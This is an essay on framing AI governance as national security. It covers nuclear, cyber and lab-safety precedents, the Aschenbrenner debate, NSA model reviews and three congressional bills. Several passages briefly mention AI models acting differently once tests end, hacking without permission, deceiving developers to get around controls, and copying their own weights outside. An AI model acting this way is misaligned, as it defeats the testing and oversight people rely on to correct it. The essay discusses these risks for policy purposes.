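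*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends Sears's argument to explain why states kept nuclear weapons. When scientists invented the bomb, leaders disagreed about whether it endangered everyone. By the time most people accepted that it did, armies and alliances depended on the bomb. Nuclear deterrence also has a low chance of failing in any one year, so each generation can benefit and leave most of the risk to later ones. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has about a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the paper, suggests that AI companies may face a similar temptation, because each more powerful model earns more money and adds only a little risk.

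### The argument over Aschenbrenner

In July 2024, a writer using the name GideonF posted *Against Aschenbrenner* on the Effective Altruism Forum, applying Sears's thesis to the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentioned "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It used "existential" seven times, but only one use clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to humanity. Three others described a race with China.

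GideonF's main claim was that security language helps create the race it describes. Once a government believes it must lead in AI to survive, pausing looks like surrender, and even a safe lead may not persuade it to slow down. For example, the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed. GideonF also thought that a nuclear power might attack if it expected a rival's AI to make its nuclear arsenal useless. And since the most advanced AI could cost more than companies would pay, a government that treated it as a national emergency might develop it years sooner.

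Stephen Clare objected that GideonF had written as if governments were simply choosing between stories, when incentives limit what they can choose. This was the best objection in the replies. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because any country could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. Clare also thought Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation, but he wanted evidence that the national approach was more dangerous overall than a treaty that might collapse. Charlie Harrison suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric. Seth Herd agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives but still thought he was more likely to be right about what to do.

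GideonF admitted missing Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but answered that even if a treaty would be unstable, a national race would not be the best remaining choice, because governments could still use ordinary regulation and technical standards. This is a good reply because much of what governments had done about AI by then involved neither a treaty nor an emergency.

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI do what people intend. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a year or two would leave enough time to get safety right. If he is correct, racing could make AI safer, but a short lead would help little if the problem takes decades to solve. Even a short lead may be hard to keep. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project and found that Soviet spies had broken its secrecy, so he expects important ideas about AI to leak too.

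Events since 2024 partly support each side. The American government used national security powers to hold back two of the country's best models, which a government that cared only about winning a race would be unlikely to do. But the same order cut off British testers, the kind of damage to cooperation that Sears's thesis predicts.

### Is AI cyber war again?

Johansmeyer (2025) drew the most direct warning from the cyber precedent in *AI and Cyber*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. He argued that fear of AI in cyber security was following the path of "cyberwar", which analysts had announced in 1993 but two decades of evidence failed to support. He took the reliance of writers on AI on words such as "could" and "may" as a sign that they lacked evidence, and argued that they overlooked how AI would help defenders. He thought hyperbole was a bigger problem than AI itself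 and wanted governments to slow down before the fear became impossible to reverse.

Johansmeyer's view of AI's abilities is now out of date. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations, and that the model had done most of the work. By April 2026 Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws. Johansmeyer's test would also reject true warnings along with false ones, because a warning about something that has not happened yet has to use words like "could". He cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as an example of alarm about misuse, but its single sentence mentioned neither misuse nor hacking.

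His argument about consequences has held up better. The sceptics of cyber war accepted that hackers could break into things but denied that break-ins would bring down societies, and nothing in the public record of AI-assisted hacking so far contradicts them. He was also right that defenders would benefit, since Anthropic gave Mythos first to organizations that could repair the flaws it found. But many of them repair flaws slowly, and a tool that finds flaws quickly helps attackers until defenders install the patches.

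*Naming is framing* (Potter, 2025) compares the vocabulary of cyber security with that of AI. People in cyber security have long called users the "weakest link", which Potter considers one of the field's mistakes. The phrase blames therson who clicked on a bad link rather than the designers of the system. Potter thinks that terms such as "hallucination" and "black box" similarly hide the people responsible for AI systems, and wants governance reform to begin with language. Clearer terms would help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or the effect of AI on national security, which makes it hard for researchers and funders to know what they are agreeing to. But a new name does not always bring a new policy. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and then started a fund for alignment research.

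The cyber precedent can also support the opposite lesson. *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, 2025) uses it to argue that rules can encourage innovation. That paper is about the routine work of protecting banks and networks, while Johansmeyer wrote about predictions of war. Writers can therefore often get the lesson they want by choosing which part of the history to compare with AI.

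### What an analogy can do

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics often say the two technologies are too different, because AI is software with many uses, private companies develop it, and inspectors can't detect it the way they detect uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but finds three ways the comparison can be useful even if the technologies aren't closely similar.

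AI policy can borrow concepts from nuclear history. The sabotage plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, adapts the Cold War idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. Differences between the two technologies can also serve as warnings. Many scholars have asked whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most conclude that copying it would fail because software changes fast and is hard to monitor. Finally, because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as naive.

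Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without taking lessons from it, so her review was likely to find the analogy useful. The third use also needs more caution than she gives it, because the Manhattan Project can legitimize a secret national race as easily as the Baruch Plan can legitimize international control.

She also reports limits that apply to climate, cyber and biodefense as much as to the bomb. Nobody can rerun history without the security label, and a single case may owe its outcome to chance. The best comparison may change faster than scholars can publish. These fields can therefore show how a policy might go wrong, as the NSA's secret flaw did, but we can't use them to estimate how likely AI policy is to go the same way.

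### Where AI differs from all three

Private companies have been important in all of these fields, but their position in AI is new. In cybersecurity they mostly owned the systems that needed protecting, while in AI they also own the capability that worries the government and have much of the expertise needed to judge it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided which fifty or so organizations could use one of the most powerful hacking tools in existence, whereas no drug company ever decided who would receive the smallpox vaccine in the national stockpile. The government has since gained a say over early access, but it still depends on companies to build the models and report what goes wrong with them.

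AI can also cause harm without an enemy, and the older fields are only a partial guide to that kind of harm. Climate change has no enemy either, but a storm does not respond to the people preparing for it. An AI system might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, which would mislead officials who rely on the test. Models have already hacked into systems without permission, and an agency that looks for a foreign actor behind every intrusion could easily misread such a case.

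For this kind of harm, the closest precedent is the high-containment laboratory, where the people trying to protect the public handle the dangerous material themselves. Neither the infection that Texas A&M hid nor the unlisted vials at Fort Detrick required an enemy, and screening staff for terrorist links would not have uncovered either. The blame-free investigations that GAO suggested for laboratories would suit AI companies better than most of what governments have borrowed from cyber security.

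## Can AI policy gain money and speed from a security framing without secrecy and military control?

Some of the harm in the earlier fields came from choices governments could have made differently. Officials let the NSA conduct its own reviews of software flaws for years, and nobody kept a list of high-containment laboratories. AI policy might therefore keep the speed that a security framing brings, and perhaps attract money, while avoiding some of the harms. The table pairs the main harms with possible remedies.

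| Cost in the earlier fields | Possible remedy for AI | What the remedy would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secret rules | Published criteria for early access to models | Let a company predict the decision and challenge it |
| Agencies that checked their own work | Outside assessors | Tell Congress when an agency overrules them |
| More authority for military and intelligence bodies | A civilian regulator created by law | Hire enough experts to form its own judgement |
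| Spending skewed towards one feared attack | Shared funding for accidents and misuse | Reserve part of the money for accidents |
| Emergency powers used without explanation | Rules set in advance, and emergency orders that expire | Make officials give reasons that a court can review |

### Checking the NSA's work

Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are private or university-run organizations that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.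 They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies.

Federal officials would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine cloud-computing services before government agencies use them. FedRAMP approval has often taken a year or more, while the June order gives the government 30 days with an AI model. According to the proposal, another assessor would add time, but the delay would be manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Pentagon.

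The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the security agencies. The NSA sponsors one of the four that the proposal names, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor that relies on the NSA for its budget would find it hard to tell the NSA it is wrong. The Energy Department's national laboratories are also federally funded research centres and handle classified work, so some of them might be a better choice. Any assessor could only advise, like the biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers. Congress would need to hear about disagreements, or the NSA could ignore the advice without anyone noticing.

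The second half of the proposal concerns the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order neither defines the term nor limits how long their privileged access may last. A law firm has already advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when the White House previewed its framework.

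The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what a partner does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified, and an enemy would learn nothing about the hacking tests. But publishing criteria is not enough. The White House published criteria for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2017, but the first public count of decisions covers 2023. NIST would also have to publish how many organizations applied and how many the government refused.

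### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress first asked for information. Six days after the June recall, two Democrats and two Republicans asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority and technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026) asked which officials make these decisions and whether independent experts can take part.

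By December there were three serious bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
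| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before a company uses a model even internally |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan has since revised, large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and a redacted copy of a yearly audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Every frontier developer would have had to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and tell the regulator about serious incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The SAFE AI Act would also require safety plans and incident reports, according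 to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Before the MONITOR Act, Schiff wanted independent monitors inside AI companies to report the risks they found (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

Companies worry about what such reports would reveal. The trade group NetChoice said the audits in an earlier draft law could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July FRONTIER bill let companies redact their reports to protect trade secrets and national security. These exceptions are reasonable, but a company could use them to hide an embarrassing test result unless the regulator compared the public version with the full one.

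Civilian control requires a role for Congress and the courts as well as a regulator in a civilian department. The Commerce Department is civilian, yet it ordered the June recall without explaining the danger. Under the July bill, the department could still have stopped a model quickly, using a provisional emergency order that could last up to 45 days, well beyond the 18 days of the recall. But it would have had to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order, send the order to Congress, and defend it at a hearing if the company asked for one. The company could then have gone to court.

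The recall might not have met the July bill's definition of danger either. The bill counted a model's help with a cyber weapon only if that help was "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic said other models could find the same flaws. The bill also made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials could have avoided that clause by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export control, so Congress would need to word the clause more broadly to prevent a repeat of June.

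All of this depends on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan, warns that CAISI can enforce a testing requirement only as far as its people and tools allow. It also suggests that, with only about five leading AI companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, which favours the SAFE AI Act's approach. In June a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

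Just Security raises the concern that a mandatory system would further entrench the largest AI companies. The July bill partly addressed this by requiring continuous outside assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The exemption would spare small companies the burden of assessment, but it would not give them early access to other developers' models.

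### Paying for accidents and misuse together

Emergency planners use the term "all-hazards" for preparations that help in many kinds of disaster. A hospital needs spare beds and a working generator whether it faces an attack, a flood or an epidemic. In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created BARDA. But anthrax vaccine continued to dominate the national stockpile's budget. A broad mandate evidently does little if the same products and suppliers keep their share of the money.

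Some AI spending would be useful in the same general way. Whether a criminal misused a model or it malfunctioned, investigators need records of what it did, and companies need to be able to shut it down. The July FRONTIER bill already covered both misuse and malfunction. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The cause could be a person using the model to make a weapon, a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

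Other work serves only one purpose. Better locks on a data centre don't make a model more honest, and a hacking test reveals little about why a model disobeys its instructions. If Congress gave CAISI more money for "AI security", the agency would probably spend it on misuse, which the Commerce Department has told it to study. An all-hazards budget would therefore need to reserve a share for malfunction, or include a separate fund like the British institute's fund for alignment research. It would still miss gradual harms such as job losses, which don't occur as a single incident.

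### Rules or emergency powers?

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks produces more lasting and cooperative policy than naming threats, and that governments should handle AI through conventional policymaking without routinely securitizing it. A practical reason is that companies can prepare for published rules. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026) objected that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Developers can't design safeguards to meet an unknown standard, so such secrecy may make models less safe as well as treating companies unfairly.

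Emergency powers also suit sudden dangers better than slow ones. An official can recall a model after learning of a jailbreak, but is unlikely to declare an emergency when a company's safety testing gets a little worse each month. Inspectors with a published standard could object much earlier.

The obvious reply is that ordinary politics had plenty of time and produced no binding federal rules for advanced AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an administration that spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and changed its position only after the Mythos announcement. Congress can draft bills quickly when alarmed, though they bind nobody until they become law. The FRONTIER Act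 went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks (*Congress moves at tech pace*), about as long as the White House took to respond to Mythos.

Even a law might be slow, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until the middle of 2028. This delay is a good argument for a temporary power to stop a dangerous model, which the Act would provide almost immediately, but it does not justify keeping the rules secret in the meantime. Slowness was also only one reason for the lack of rules, and another was that the administration had set out to challenge state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of agreement across such state proposals that developers should adopt and publish safety plans.

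Supporters of a security approach also argue that civilians can't judge urgent dangers without classified knowledge. A regulator may well need to know which foreign hackers could exploit a model, and the NSA is best placed to tell it. The regulator's staff would need security clearances, but the regulator could still make the decision. Controls on dangerous germs already combine security screening with civilian management. This arrangement could fail for AI if the regulator had too few experts to question what the NSA told it, as happened with the NSA's encryption advice to NIST.

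### What to leave with the security agencies

Desecuritization can apply to part of a field. Protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, is the best candidate to stay inside security institutions. Foreign spies have reason to steal the weights, and publishing the details of the defences would help the thieves. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that protecting models takes both ordinary computer security and measures designed for AI. Intelligence agencies can add warnings about who is trying to break in. The content of the hacking tests should also stay inside security institutions.

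Reports of malfunctions, the rules for taking part in reviews and most safety research could move to civilian agencies and be public by default. The White House could start by appointing a civilian to chair the president's task force. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* records that when Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted a comprehensive approach to AI safety, they had to write to the Director of National Intelligence because he chairs the task force. A civilian chair could consult him about spies without giving him authority over auditors and product faults.

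Some incidents would fit neither side. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, investigators might mistake this for a theft and search for a foreign thief. The July FRONTIER bill sensibly directed reports of both stolen weights and lost control to the same civilian official, who could bring in the security agencies once the cause was clearer.

AI policy work that leaves the security agencies might also lose money and attention, since CAISI had little of either before people feared AI hacking. That is a reason to secure the civilian budget before moving the work.

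Time limits are another way to desecuritize, but they often fail. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Under a stricter rule in the July FRONTIER bill, a final order would expire after 90 days, and officials could renew it only with a new finding of danger.

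### What other industries have tried

The SAFE AI Act's idea of placing government evaluators inside companies has a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They can see problems that a company might leave out of a report, but they don't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, though inspectors were based at the site.

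The licensing in the MONITOR Act resembles drug approval, in which a company must convince the FDA that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA protects trade secrets and still publishes the reasons for many of its decisions, so a regulator can keep evidence confidential and remain accountable to the public. But a standard review takes most of a year, and AI companies release new models every few months. Officials would have to work much faster or accept long delays in releasing models.

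Private assessors have a worse record when they depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments, and many of the investments with top grades later failed. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. The July FRONTIER bill would have required each of the largest developers to hire its own assessor. To limit the danger, the government would have licensed the assessors, and Congress's audit agency would have reported every year on their independence.

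Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to keep a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Governments have limited how much of a dangerous thing a company may make, but there is no close precedent for limiting how quickly a product may become more capable. Before setting such a limit, CAISI would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game.
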